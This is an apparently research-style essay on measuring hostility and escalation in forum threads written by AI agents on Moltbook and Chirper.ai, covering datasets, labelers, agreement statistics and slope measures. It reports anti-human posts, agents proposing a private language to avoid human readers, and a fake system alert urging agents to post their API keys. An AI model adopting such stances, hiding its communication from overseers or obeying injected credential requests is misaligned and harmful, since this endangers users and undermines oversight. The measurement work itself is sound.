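# Measuring how hostility changes with reply depth in forum threads written by AI agents

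## Forums written by AI agents and how their threads are built

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, programs in which a large language model reads text, chooses an action and carries it out with software tools, mostly without a person approving each step. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened the site in late January 2026. It closely resembles Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities called submolts, and other agents comment on the posts, reply to each other's comments and vote. People can read everything, but the site has no button for them to post. Researchers had not previously had a large, mixed population of agents, set up by thousands of different people, talking in public for months. They want to know, among other things, whether the agents become more hostile, to each other or toward humans, as the replies under a post accumulate.

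Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, 2026 (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) reports no jump or drop in daily activity around that date. By autumn 2026, the site was much quieter than at its launch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that the number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 and then fell by more than a factor of ten. In early October, the site still received roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day.

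The number of registered accounts is a poor guide to how many people run a forum's agents or how many of those agents participate. When Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents, the security firm Wiz traced them to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each, and De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 agents that had ever posted or commented.

### How an agent joins and what it does there

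Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. The owner installs it on a computer and connects it to a messaging app and to a language model such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. OpenClaw gets instructions for new tasks from "skills", which are text files, sometimes with scripts attached, and agents join Moltbook through one such skill. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents signed up in the site's first days. The owner sent the agent a link to the skill file. The agent followed the commands in the file to register an account and sent back a claim link, and the owner then posted a tweet to prove ownership.

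After that the agent returns by itself. OpenClaw has a scheduler, the heartbeat, which by default starts a checklist of recurring tasks every 30 minutes, and the Moltbook skill includes an instruction to add the site to this checklist. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent then downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows its steps. It looks at the feed, perhaps comments on a post or writes one of its own, and stops until the next round. The version of the instructions that Willison copied on January 30 gave an interval of four hours or more between visits, while the version quoted in *Form Without Function* gives 30 minutes. A third file, which Moltbook added later, limits how often agents may act. Thousands of agents follow these same files, and edits to them have changed how much the agents post and comment.

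An agent on Moltbook starts a session, reads what the feed shows it, writes something and leaves, rather than staying in the conversation as a person in an argument would. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions. A chain of five replies may come from five agents that each looked at the thread once, or from two agents that kept coming back. The second case is closer to what most people picture when they hear that a thread has turned hostile.

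Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents that looks like X (formerly Twitter), opened in April 2023, before Moltbook. A person writes a short description of a character and can then only watch, while the site's language model controls what the character posts, whom it follows and what it answers. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reported over 45,000 accounts on the site, all of which ran on ChatGPT at the time. In the later period that *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) covers, the site mainly used Claude 3.7. Each agent chose from a short list of candidate actions and had a brief text summary of whether earlier encounters with another account had gone well or badly. Researchers have also measured toxicity on Chirper.ai, for instance in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026). Such measurements mean different things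 on the two sites because one company picks the model and the surrounding prompt for every agent on Chirper.ai, while each owner picks them on Moltbook, apart from the shared instruction files.

### Why people ask about escalation

Within days of Moltbook's opening, screenshots of posts that seemed to be aimed at humans had spread widely on social media. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* described an agent complaining that "the humans are screenshotting us", after which other agents proposed a private language. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* collected more examples, including the manifesto of a self-declared agent government called the Claw Republic and some posts that looked adversarial toward the agents' own users. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study, listed "anti-humanity ideology" among the risky content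 in 44,411 posts from before February 1. A risk report by Riegler and Gautam, summarized by Zerhoudi and colleagues, found widespread anti-human sentiment in 19,802 posts.

An anti-human manifesto is one post from one account, so it shows very little about how agents behave together. The worry is that the next agent may agree with the post, and the one after that may agree more strongly, until the thread reaches a position that none of the agents would have started from. This could happen because a language model bases its reply on the text that precedes it. But developers also train these models to be polite and helpful, and a polite reply gives the next agent polite text to continue from, so threads could instead become less hostile as they deepen. Finding out which effect is stronger requires measuring real threads.

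The early anecdotes about Moltbook are not conclusive, partly because nobody knows how many are real. Platformer reported that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake. The Next Web reported in *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* that one particularly dramatic post came from a person who had used a hole in the site's database to write under an agent's name. Owners can also ask their agents to post something. Astral Codex Ten argued that comments arrive too fast and in too large numbers for humans to be behind all of them, but that any single striking post might still be a human's idea. That seems right, and it is a reason to rely on counts from many ordinary comments rather than on a collection of memorable ones.

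### A small reply tree

A thread is a post together with all its comments. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) state that each comment has exactly one parent, either the post or another comment, so the thread forms a tree. Here is an invented example.

- Post (depth 0): an agent complains that its owner has deleted its notes.
  - Comment A (depth 1), in reply to the post: advice to keep a backup.
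    - Comment B (depth 2), in reply to A: a warning that humans cannot be trusted with backups.
      - Comment C (depth 3), in reply to B: a jibe that B's author is a paranoid fool.
    - Comment D (depth 2), in reply to A: thanks for the advice.
  - Comment E (depth 1), in reply to the post, a day after all the others: sympathy.

Reply depth is the number of steps from a message back to the post. C replies to B, B replies to A, and A replies to the post, so C has depth 3. Depth is different from order of arrival. E is the last message in the thread but has depth 1, and its author may never have seen B or C. "Later in the thread" can mean further down a chain of replies or later in time, and a thread could grow more hostile in one sense but not the other.

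Calculating depth from real data is easy as long as the data are complete. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, describe the relevant field in the data they used, which stores for each comment the identifier of its parent. A researcher follows these links upward and counts. If B is missing from the data, though, the chain from C breaks, and the researcher has to drop C or guess its depth. (Most actual threads are flatter than the example: Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6 percent of conversations no reply ever received a reply.)

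### The public data sets

Research teams have published several large collections of Moltbook posts and comments. The three that come up most often here are the Moltbook Observatory Archive of Gautam and colleagues, the corpus Zerhoudi and colleagues gathered at the University of Passau, and MoltNet, which Feng and colleagues compiled from ten existing public sources. The crawl by De Marzo and colleagues at the University of Konstanz is the largest collection and covers the longest period.

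| Data set | Period (2026) | Posts | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observatory Archive | January 27 to April 14 | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 |
| Passau corpus | January 27 to March 9 | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million |
| MoltNet | January 27 to February 28 | 1,044,201 | 3,156,286 |
| Konstanz crawl | January 27 to October 6 | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 |

The Observatory Archive has twice as many posts as the Passau corpus but less than a fifth of the comments, although it covers five more weeks. This is because its software checks Moltbook for new posts every two minutes, but began collecting comments only on February 2 and runs into the site's request limits. Of the posts that had comments according to Moltbook's own counter, only 23.8 percent have any in the archive. The archive also keeps growing, so studies that use it can draw on very different data. Manik and Wang used 5,712 comments from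 an early snapshot, while *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which covers January 28 to February 5, used 345,580.

The gaps in the Passau corpus affect measurements of depth more directly. Moltbook's API did not let the crawler page through deep comment threads, so its regular pass missed some nested comments. The team later fetched the full threads for 7,243 posts with many comments, so the corpus covers deep replies better under busy posts than under the rest.

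In the Konstanz crawl, De Marzo and colleagues guarantee complete threads only for posts with fewer than 100 comments. Posts above that threshold make up 0.49 percent of the total but hold about 62 percent of all comments. Bots had also flooded 33,578 posts with spam, and those posts account for about half of the stored comments. Anyone calculating a per-comment rate first has to decide how to handle them.

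All four collections include the same opening weeks of the same site. When studies based on different collections agree, their findings are somewhat less likely to result from how one crawler gathered the data, but the agreement is not evidence about agent forums in general.

### How a comment gets its label

The raw data contain no labels for hostility, which here covers toxic language, contempt, conflict between participants and a negative stance toward humans. The Observatory Archive includes a sentiment score for posts, but the score comes from methods made for human writing, and Gautam and colleagues warn that nobody has checked its accuracy on text written by agents. Each study therefore needs its own labeler, which can be a text classifier, a language model with a written instruction, or a human rater. To judge an automatic labeler, researchers have people label a sample of the same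 comments and use their labels as the reference.

Suppose human raters read 200 comments and find 20 of them hostile. An automatic labeler marks 16 of those 20 as hostile, along with 9 of the other 180.

The labeler's true-positive rate is the share of hostile comments that it marks as hostile, 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. Its false-positive rate is the share of other comments that it wrongly marks as hostile, 9 out of 180, or 5 percent. Because hostile comments are rare in this sample, even a 5 percent false-positive rate means that 9 of the labeler's 25 marks are wrong. The labeler marks 12.5 percent of all comments as hostile, compared with the human figure of 10 percent.

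The labeler and the human raters agree on 187 of the 200 comments, or 93.5 percent. This flatters the labeler, because a program that marked nothing at all would agree with the raters on 90 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the labeler had scattered its 25 marks at random, the two sides would have agreed on "hostile" for 10% × 12.5% = 1.25% of comments and on "not hostile" for 90% × 87.5% = 78.75%. Chance agreement is therefore 80%, and kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the program that marks nothing would get, means agreement no better than chance.

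Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between two human raters. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, two annotators independently labeled 100 Moltbook posts and reached a kappa of 0.82 on topic but only 0.44 on toxicity, which they rated on a five-level scale. After they discussed their disagreements, rewrote the guidelines and labeled the same posts again, the kappa for toxicity rose to 0.75. It was 0.71 on the rest of the sample. People who have agreed on written rules can evidently label toxicity on Moltbook fairly consistently, but without such rules they may mean quite different things by the word.

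### The question

Using each comment's depth and labels, one can calculate whether hostility escalates within a thread, meaning that the share of hostile comments rises from one reply level to the next, and identify whom the hostility is aimed at.

The words "within the same thread" are needed because some threads are more hostile than others from the start. If quarrelsome posts attract longer chains of replies, deep comments across the whole site will be more hostile than shallow ones even if no single thread gets worse. Hostility toward humans and hostility toward other agents need separate counts because they can change independently. In the invented thread above, B is hostile to humans but civil to the agent it answers, while C insults an agent in reply to an attack on humans. If both comments were simply labeled "hostile", the hostile share would rise from 50 percent at depth 2, where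 D is friendly, to 100 percent at depth 3. With separate counts, hostility toward humans falls from 50 percent to zero over the same step, and hostility toward other agents rises from zero to 100 percent.

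## Toxicity, contempt, conflict and stance toward humans

The form of a hostile message matters as well as its target. An agent can insult someone crudely or condescend to them politely, and a labeler that catches insults will often miss polite condescension. Four concepts cover most of what researchers have tried to measure on agent forums.

- Toxicity is rude, insulting or disrespectful language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.
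- Contempt is the treatment of a person or group as inferior or worthless. It can be polite.
- Conflict is explicit antagonism directed at another participant in the thread. Mere disagreement does not count.
- Stance toward humans is whether a message is favorable, unfavorable or neutral toward humans as a group, whatever its tone.

Toxicity, contempt, conflict and an unfavorable stance toward humans can each occur without the others. An agent that writes "Humans are adorable, they try so hard, and we'll take good care of them" has a favorable stance but is contemptuous, talking about humans the way some adults talk about children. An agent that writes "Humans delete our notes without asking, and they should stop" has an unfavorable stance but treats humans as people who can behave better. An agent that tells another "I don't believe you ran any of those tests, and I'd like you to stop replying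 to me" has started a conflict without using a rude word.

Toxicity without conflict also occurs on Moltbook. One post that Jiang and colleagues quote as an example of toxicity crudely mocks an agent called KingMolt, which had demanded upvotes as pledges of loyalty. The post opens a new thread in which KingMolt is not (yet) a participant, so it is not conflict in the sense used here.

### Four test messages

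Here are four invented messages, with a name for each.

- The obsolescence argument: "I'm grateful for everything humans have done. Their part is over, though, and the world will run better without them."
- The insult: "You moron. Humans built every server you run on, and all you do is whine about them."
- The joke: "My human had me convert a PDF to Word and then back to PDF. Kill all humans. Anyway, the file's attached."
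- The error report: "The operator typed the wrong date into the backup script. The job failed and 40 files are gone."

The table gives untested predictions for each kind of instrument, based on its definition and how such classifiers usually behave.

| Message | Toxicity classifier | Sentiment classifier | Conflict question | Stance question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obsolescence argument | Not toxic | Positive or neutral | No | Unfavorable |
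| Insult | Toxic | Negative | Yes | Favorable |
| Joke | Probably toxic | Negative or neutral | No | Neutral, if the labeler gets the joke |
| Error report | Not toxic | Negative | No | Neutral |

A toxicity classifier used to find anti-human messages would flag the insult, which defends humans, and miss the obsolescence argument, the only one of the four messages whose writer seriously wants humans gone. A search for negative sentiment would do no better, because it would also return the error report.

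On Chirper.ai, #KillAllHumans was the main hashtag in a large group of toxic posts about humans. According to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, the hashtag refers to a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration", and 91 of the roughly 32,000 agents helped spread it, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights. Some of those posts may be sincere, in whatever sense applies to a language model, and others are probably role-play. A classifier that reacts to the word "kill" cannot separate them. Keyword matching, which *Agents in the Wild* used to find conflict as well as pro-human and anti-human content, has the same weakness even more strongly. A list that contains "kill all humans" will flag the joke every time, while the argument that humans are obsolete contains no word that would obviously belong on such a list.

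### Perspective and the stance prompt on Chirper.ai

Perspective, a Google service that is closing down, gives a text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to see it as toxic. Its developers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and the definition of toxicity above is close to theirs. The Chirper.ai study counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.5, a cutoff taken from research on human social media. By this rule, 31 percent of the agents had written at least one toxic post.

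A cutoff of 0.5 means that a post counts only if a reader is more likely than not to find it toxic. The measure therefore misses milder rudeness and any increase in toxicity that stays below the cutoff. As evidence of Perspective's accuracy, the study relies on earlier research in which the tool did as well as three human annotators combined, but that research used comments written by people. The study lists errors in Perspective among its limitations but reports no comparison with human labels on the agents' posts, so it is unknown how many of the posts it counts as toxic a human reader would also call toxic.

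To measure stance, the same researchers used GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify whether a post's author has a positive, negative or neutral opinion of humans, or whether the post is irrelevant. They discarded the irrelevant posts, scored the others +1, −1 or 0, and averaged the scores for each agent. Many agents had averages near +1 or −1.

Of the instruments researchers have used on agent text, this one comes closest to measuring stance as defined above, because its question is about opinion, not tone. But the prompt does not specify humans as a group, so a complaint about one careless owner could count as a negative opinion of humans. It also gives no guidance on irony. The researchers justify their choice of model by its performance in stance detection generally and report no human check of these labels, although two human annotators settled the hard cases for the political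 leaning labels in the same study.

Their emotion classifier found 25.5 percent less joy and 5 percent more anger in posts about humans than in all posts, but also 12.5 percent more optimism. It would be hard to guess from these results that the agents had split into two camps, so a separate question about stance is worth having.

### The five-level scale and its "manipulative" level

Jiang and colleagues sort Moltbook posts into five levels, numbered from 0 to 4. In their data, 73 percent of posts were safe (level 0), 8.4 percent edgy (level 1), 10.4 percent toxic (level 2), 6.7 percent manipulative (level 3) and 1.4 percent malicious (level 4).

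The scale from 0 to 4 measures two different things. Levels 0 to 2 measure how rude or demeaning a post is, with level 2 covering insults, harassment and hate speech. Levels 3 and 4 measure whether the post tries to steer or exploit its readers. The example of a malicious post is a fake system alert that tells agents to publish their passwords and API keys. It is dangerous but not rude, so Perspective would probably give it a low score. If the average level rose with reply depth, this could therefore mean more insults or more scams.

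Level 3 of the codebook, which covers manipulative posts, groups anti-human rhetoric with love-bombing (winning someone over with excessive flattery), fear appeals, exclusionary language and demands for obedience. The printed example invites agents to join the "Church of MEOWL", whose token holders will be spared when Skynet rises. A count of manipulative posts is therefore a poor guide to how many posts are against humans.

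It doesn't even set an upper limit. Jiang and colleagues found that a single agent, Hackerclaw, had flooded the site with 4,535 nearly identical posts, a tenth of their data set, built around slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". Level 3 contains only 2,977 posts, so at least 1,500 of Hackerclaw's posts must have received some other label. Posts that say almost the same thing about humans evidently ended up at different levels.

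GPT-5.2 assigned the labels, and it matched the human labels on 350 of the 381 posts that people had also labeled (91.86 percent). It is unclear from the paper whether this figure refers to the toxicity level, the topic or both. If it refers to the toxicity level and the sample resembles the full data set, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82, which is good. But such a sample would contain only around 26 manipulative posts and five malicious ones, too few to show how well the model recognizes either. The sample also contained no comments, which are what a study of reply depth needs.

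The company 10a Labs used nearly the same categories, without the edgy level, in *When Agents Talk* (2026). A language model classified 228,684 Moltbook posts from January 28 to February 13 and found 3.7 percent toxic and 12.9 percent manipulative. Manipulative posts thus outnumber toxic ones by more than three to one, whereas toxic posts outnumber manipulative ones by about three to two in the data of Jiang and colleagues, which end on January 31. The forum was changing quickly, so some of the difference may be real. Some could also arise because 10a Labs kept only the most severe label for posts with several kinds of harmful content, so an insulting anti-human manifesto counts as manipulative but not as toxic.

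Experts at 10a Labs reviewed about 400 of the labeled posts and improved the prompts as they went. They describe the classifier as reliable for the benign, toxic and malicious categories but give no agreement figure. They disagreed with it most often about the "manipulative" category, which they warn may include too much. Anti-human posts are also supposed to go in this category, so the label that matters most for measuring stance toward humans is the least dependable.

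### Labels spread by similarity

Zerhoudi and colleagues wanted to assign the same five levels to a much larger set of 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments without paying for a language model to process each one, so they used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The Passau team started with the 44,376 labeled posts that Jiang and colleagues had published. For each toxicity level, they grouped the posts at that level into 20 clusters on the map and computed each cluster's center. They then gave each new comment the toxicity level of the nearest center. They assigned topics the same way.

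The quality of the result depends first on the starting labels. Zerhoudi and colleagues say two human experts produced these, but Jiang and colleagues report that people labeled only 381 of the posts and GPT-5.2 labeled the full set. The Passau labels therefore mostly approximate a language model's labels, and the report on them includes no accuracy check against human labels for the comments.

The method's larger weakness is that a position on such a map depends heavily on what a text is about. "Never paste your API key into a reply" and "Paste your API key into a reply" would probably be close neighbors, although one of them is a warning and the other is an attack. In the same way, a calm comment about elections may land near angry comments about elections and receive their label. The published figures look as if this happened often:

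| Topic and level | Jiang and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics, safe | 39.74% | 0.22% |
| Viewpoint, safe | 50.24% | 10.00% |
| Technology, safe | 93.11% | 66.93% |
| Economics, malicious | 6.34% | 48.46% |

The two sets of figures cover different periods, and only the Passau figures include comments, so we wouldn't expect them to match. But it is hard to believe that only one in 450 messages about politics was harmless. More plausibly, the method treated political topics as a sign of provocation, and talk of tokens and wallets as a sign of fraud.

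The equal number of clusters may have made this worse. The malicious level had 633 starting posts and the safe level had 32,399, but both got 20 centers, so each malicious center represents about 32 posts and each safe center about 1,620. Nothing in the procedure corrects for how rare malicious posts are, so a rare label can be assigned far more often than it should be. The malicious share rose from 1.4 percent in the starting set to 7.2 percent in the Passau data, but the toxic share fell from 10.4 to 3.1 percent, so the errors do not all go in one direction.

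A change of subject as replies get deeper can therefore look like a change of tone. If a thread drifts from software to cryptocurrency, labels spread in this way could show a rise in malicious comments even if every agent stays friendly.

### The conflict question

Feng and colleagues asked a small OpenAI model a narrower question. The model was told to answer "true" only if a text contains "confrontational, insulting, or offensive language directed toward someone else", such as a personal attack or a put-down, and "false" for disagreement or for an agent's negative remarks about itself. This question is good for distinguishing quarrels from debates. Among the four test messages, it would flag the insult but not the error report.

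It differs from conflict as defined above in that "someone else" does not have to be in the thread, so the post that mocks KingMolt would count. The joke could count too, if the model treated "all humans" as someone else. The model could hardly have required the target to be in the thread, because the prompt contains only the message and not its parent. For the same reason, it would tend to miss hostility that depends on context, such as a sarcastic "Great work, as always" under a post about a program that has just crashed again.

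The same prompt has the model label sentiment and dominant emotion before conflict. Because a language model generates its answer in order, earlier labels such as "negative" and "anger" can influence the conflict label. The three labels should therefore not count as independent evidence.

Feng and colleagues report only one check of the model's labels, and it was for a different task, recognizing whether the posts in a community follow a fixed template. They compared the model's answers with a machine-readable code in posts that create cryptocurrency tokens, and the match was nearly perfect. The conflict labels had no comparable test, and spotting hostility is much harder than spotting token posts.

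In the Passau study, Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured conflict, but they used the word to mean that one message disagrees with another. They used a classifier of argument relations, trained on public debates and social media discussions among people, and found that only 0.01 percent of the relations between messages were conflicts. A polite "no, that's wrong" would count as a conflict under their definition but not under that of Feng and colleagues.

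### Why sentiment is a poor substitute

Sentiment classifiers sort texts into positive, neutral and negative. Much of the work on Moltbook uses them, probably because they are free, fast and available for many languages. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) ran the most careful test of such classifiers on agent text. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, they labeled 300 Moltbook records by hand and ran four classifiers on them.

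| Classifier | Accuracy | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CardiffNLP Twitter-RoBERTa | 84.0% | 0.759 |
| CardiffNLP Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa | 62.3% | 0.434 |
| clapAI ModernBERT | 56.0% | 0.340 |
| tabularisai multilingual BERT | 39.0% | 0.107 |

With three possible labels, random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the last classifier was barely better than guessing. Ben Chaabane and colleagues used the best one for their main analysis. Its accuracy was measured on 300 records, so it is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, but it is still far ahead of the others.

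*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) described Moltbook as mostly neutral and mildly positive, with 13.9 percent of posts negative. Its classifier appears to be the one with a kappa of 0.107 in Ben chaabane and colleagues' study, since both papers cite the same source for it. The paper's conclusion may still be right, because the better classifier also found most posts neutral, but its own figures offer little support for it.

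Even perfect sentiment labels would not measure hostility, because sentiment is how pleasant or unpleasant a text is, whether or not the unpleasantness is directed at anyone. Many agents on Moltbook report broken interfaces, lost memories and failed jobs. If five agents describe the same bug in increasing detail, their thread could become steadily more negative even though all of them are being helpful. Sympathy can also score as negative, because a sentence like "I'm sorry, that sounds awful" uses unpleasant words. The obsolescence argument may well score as positive, because it expresses gratitude and describes a better world.

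Ben Chaabane and colleagues found that comments were more often negative than posts (19.6 versus 8.0 percent), but also more often positive (26.6 versus 12.2 percent). Comments are less neutral than posts, many of which are announcements or spam, so the higher share of negative comments does not by itself show that replies are more hostile. The researchers also caution that a neutral reply may be helpful, evasive or bland.

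Finer emotion categories don't solve the problem. Brach and colleagues ran a classifier with 28 emotion categories and found that anger was the leading emotion in 63 posts from the site's first 12 days, while Jiang and colleagues counted 4,634 toxic posts in the first five days. Brach and colleagues had first removed spam and posts with certain slurs, which must account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Either agents insult each other in a style that the emotion classifier doesn't recognize as anger, or at least one of the two labelers is badly wrong.

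### Looking for contempt

None of the instruments described so far was built to detect polite contempt, but research on human language offers some candidates. *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) studies condescension and finds that it often cannot be detected in an isolated message. Whether "let me explain this slowly" is kind or insulting, for example, depends on what the other person had asked for. A model given the surrounding discussion along with the message did better than one given only the message, which suggests that any contempt labeler for agent threads should also receive the parent message.

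Related research examines patronizing language about vulnerable groups. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) uses English news excerpts and Chinese posts from Weibo and Zhihu to study how to detect a superior attitude that is not openly aggressive. In one example, a businessman asks better-off families to "adopt poor families". The appeal is warm and well-meaning, but it casts the donors as saviors. The invented agent that finds humans adorable and promises to look after them casts itself as a savior in much the same way.

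Dehumanization is a stronger form of contempt, in which a writer denies that people are fully human. Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, distinguish hate speech, which appears on the surface of a text, from dehumanization, the attitude underlying some of it. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, looked for linguistic signs of that attitude in the *New York Times*. They found that the word "homosexual" had much stronger dehumanizing associations than "gay". Neither word is an insult, so a toxicity classifier would have little to detect. But these associations were measured across many articles, so they do not directly label a single comment.

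No published classifier of condescension or dehumanization appears to have been tested on text written by AI agents. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) comes closest, studying the stereotypes of humans that agents express on Moltbook. For now, therefore, the only sound way to label contempt in agent threads is to use human raters who can see the parent message.

Retraining an existing classifier on agent text would not be straightforward either, because some categories lose their meaning when the speaker or target is a machine. For example, calling a person a machine is a classic way to dehumanize them, but the same description is accurate for an agent, and whether it is also contemptuous depends on what the writer means to deny.

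## What escalation with reply depth means and how to calculate it

Suppose every comment on a forum has a correct label for one kind of hostility, 1 if the comment is hostile and 0 if it isn't. Researchers can calculate several measures of escalation from these labels. Even with correct labels, one measure can show hostility increasing with reply depth while another shows it decreasing, because they measure different things.

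| Statistic | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled depth slope | Across the forum, are deep comments hostile more often than shallow ones? |
| Within-thread slope | Are a thread's deep comments hostile more often than the shallow comments of the same thread? |
| Reply risk ratio | How many times as often do hostile parents get hostile replies as other parents do? |
| Transition matrix | What kinds of reply follow each kind of parent? |
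| Thread size slope | Do threads with more comments have a larger hostile share? |

Only the within-thread slope measures escalation. The other four are easy to mistake for it.

### The pooled depth slope

The pooled depth slope puts all comments together and fits a straight line to their labels by least squares. If yᵢ is a comment's label, dᵢ is its depth, and a bar marks the average over all comments, the slope in percentage points per reply level is

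pooled slope = 100 × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²

A slope of 0.5 means that the hostile share rises by about half a percentage point per level. Comments far from the average depth pull hardest on the line, so a few very long chains can decide the result. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, limit their pull by counting every comment deeper than level 10 as if it were at level 10. (Their threads begin with a comment under a news article, which has depth 0, whereas a comment on a Moltbook post has depth 1. The shift makes no difference to a slope.)

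Whether to include the opening post matters more. Many Moltbook posts are announcements or spam, so a slope that starts at depth 0 partly measures the difference between posts and comments. Starting at depth 1 is safer.

The main weakness of the pooled slope is that comments at different depths come from different sets of threads. Suppose a forum has calm threads, where 5 percent of comments at every depth are hostile, and heated threads, where 20 percent are. Many calm threads end early, so they contain 90 percent of the comments at depth 1 but only 40 percent at depth 5.

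| Depth | Comments from calm threads | Hostile share of all comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 6.5% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 20% = 10.25% |
| 5 | 40% | 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 20% = 14% |

The hostile share more than doubles over four levels, a pooled slope of almost 1.9 points per level, although no thread becomes more hostile than it was at the start. The slope correctly describes how hostility varies with depth across the forum's comments, but it does not show that individual conversations change as they deepen.

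### The within-thread slope

The within-thread slope uses the same formula but measures each comment against the averages of its own thread, d̄ₜ and ȳₜ:

within-thread slope = 100 × Σ(dᵢ − d̄ₜ)(yᵢ − ȳₜ) / Σ(dᵢ − d̄ₜ)²

Statisticians call this a regression with thread fixed effects because it gives every thread its own baseline level of hostility. In the example above, the slope is correctly zero. The two slopes can also differ greatly in real data. In the Gab and Reddit conversations that Yue and Vance analyzed, the pooled slope is negative and the within-thread slope is positive.

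A thread whose comments all have the same depth does not affect the within-thread slope. Most Moltbook threads are flat, so the slope there describes only the minority that develop chains. The slope is a weighted average of the individual threads' slopes, and an unbroken chain's weight grows roughly with the cube of its length. One chain of 50 replies therefore counts about a thousand times as much as a chain of five. Capping depth at 10 reduces this to 24 times. In a small data set, two bots stuck in a loop could dominate the result.

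Thread fixed effects also don't remove differences between the branches of one thread. If a friendly branch ends at depth 2 and a hostile one continues to depth 8, the within-thread slope will be positive even if neither branch changes its tone. Giving each branch its own baseline rules this out but discards still more of the data.

Both slopes describe a straight line. If hostility rises until depth 3 and then falls back, the slope may be close to zero, so a study should also report the hostile share at each level. Those shares need the same care as the pooled slope, because fewer threads reach each deeper level. A simple remedy is to use only threads that reach, say, depth 5, and compare the hostile shares at levels 1 to 5 within that group.

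### Reply pairs

A different approach looks at one step at a time. It breaks the threads into pairs, each made up of a parent and one reply to it, and compares the replies to hostile parents with the replies to all other parents:

reply risk ratio = P(reply hostile | parent hostile) / P(reply hostile | parent not hostile)

A ratio of 1 means that the parent's hostility does not help predict whether the reply is hostile. The ratio does not show how common hostile replies are, since 30 percent divided by 5 percent and 0.6 percent divided by 0.1 percent both equal 6.

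The transition matrix keeps the rates themselves. Each row is a kind of parent, each column a kind of reply, and each cell is the number of pairs of that combination, divided by the number of pairs in its row:

P(reply r | parent p) = N(p → r) / Σ N(p → any reply)

Here is an invented matrix with two kinds of message.

| Parent | Hostile reply | Other reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | 30% | 70% |
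| Other | 5% | 95% |

With more categories, the matrix can tell apart insults that get an apology and those that get another insult or a complaint about humans, which the single ratio cannot do.

Evidence of contagion comes from comparing rows, because a low rate of hostile replies to hostile parents is compatible with a great deal of contagion. Ben chaabane and colleagues, who built such a matrix from sentiment labels on Moltbook, tested among other things whether fewer than half of the replies to negative parents are negative. The invented matrix would pass the equivalent test for hostility, since 30 percent of replies to hostile parents are hostile, but hostile parents draw hostile replies six times as often as other parents do.

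Researchers also have to decide which pairs to count. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, leave out people's replies to themselves and all direct replies to the opening tweet, because they want to know how the participants treat each other. On Moltbook, the second rule would discard most of the data, because about 87 percent of the comments in Ben chaabane and colleagues' study are first replies, which presumably answer the post. A ratio that includes these replies mainly measures how agents react to posts, so they have to be excluded to measure how agents react to comments.

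### Contagion without escalation

Hostility can fall with reply depth even when replies to hostile comments are six times as likely to be hostile as replies to other comments. Suppose that, under the invented matrix, 10 percent of the comments at some level are hostile and all comments receive equally many replies. Out of 100 replies, 10 have a hostile parent, and 3 of those are hostile. The other 90 have a parent that isn't hostile, and 4.5 of those are hostile. The hostile share therefore falls from 10 percent to 7.5 percent at the next level.

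In general, if h is the hostile share at one level, the share at the next level is

next h = 0.30h + 0.05(1 − h) = 0.05 + 0.25h

Starting from 10 percent, the share goes to 7.5 percent, then 6.9, then 6.7. It stops changing when the next share equals the current one, so that h = 0.05 + 0.25h, which gives h = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7 percent. If a is the rate of hostile replies after hostile parents and b is the rate after other parents, the settling point is

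h* = b / (1 − a + b)

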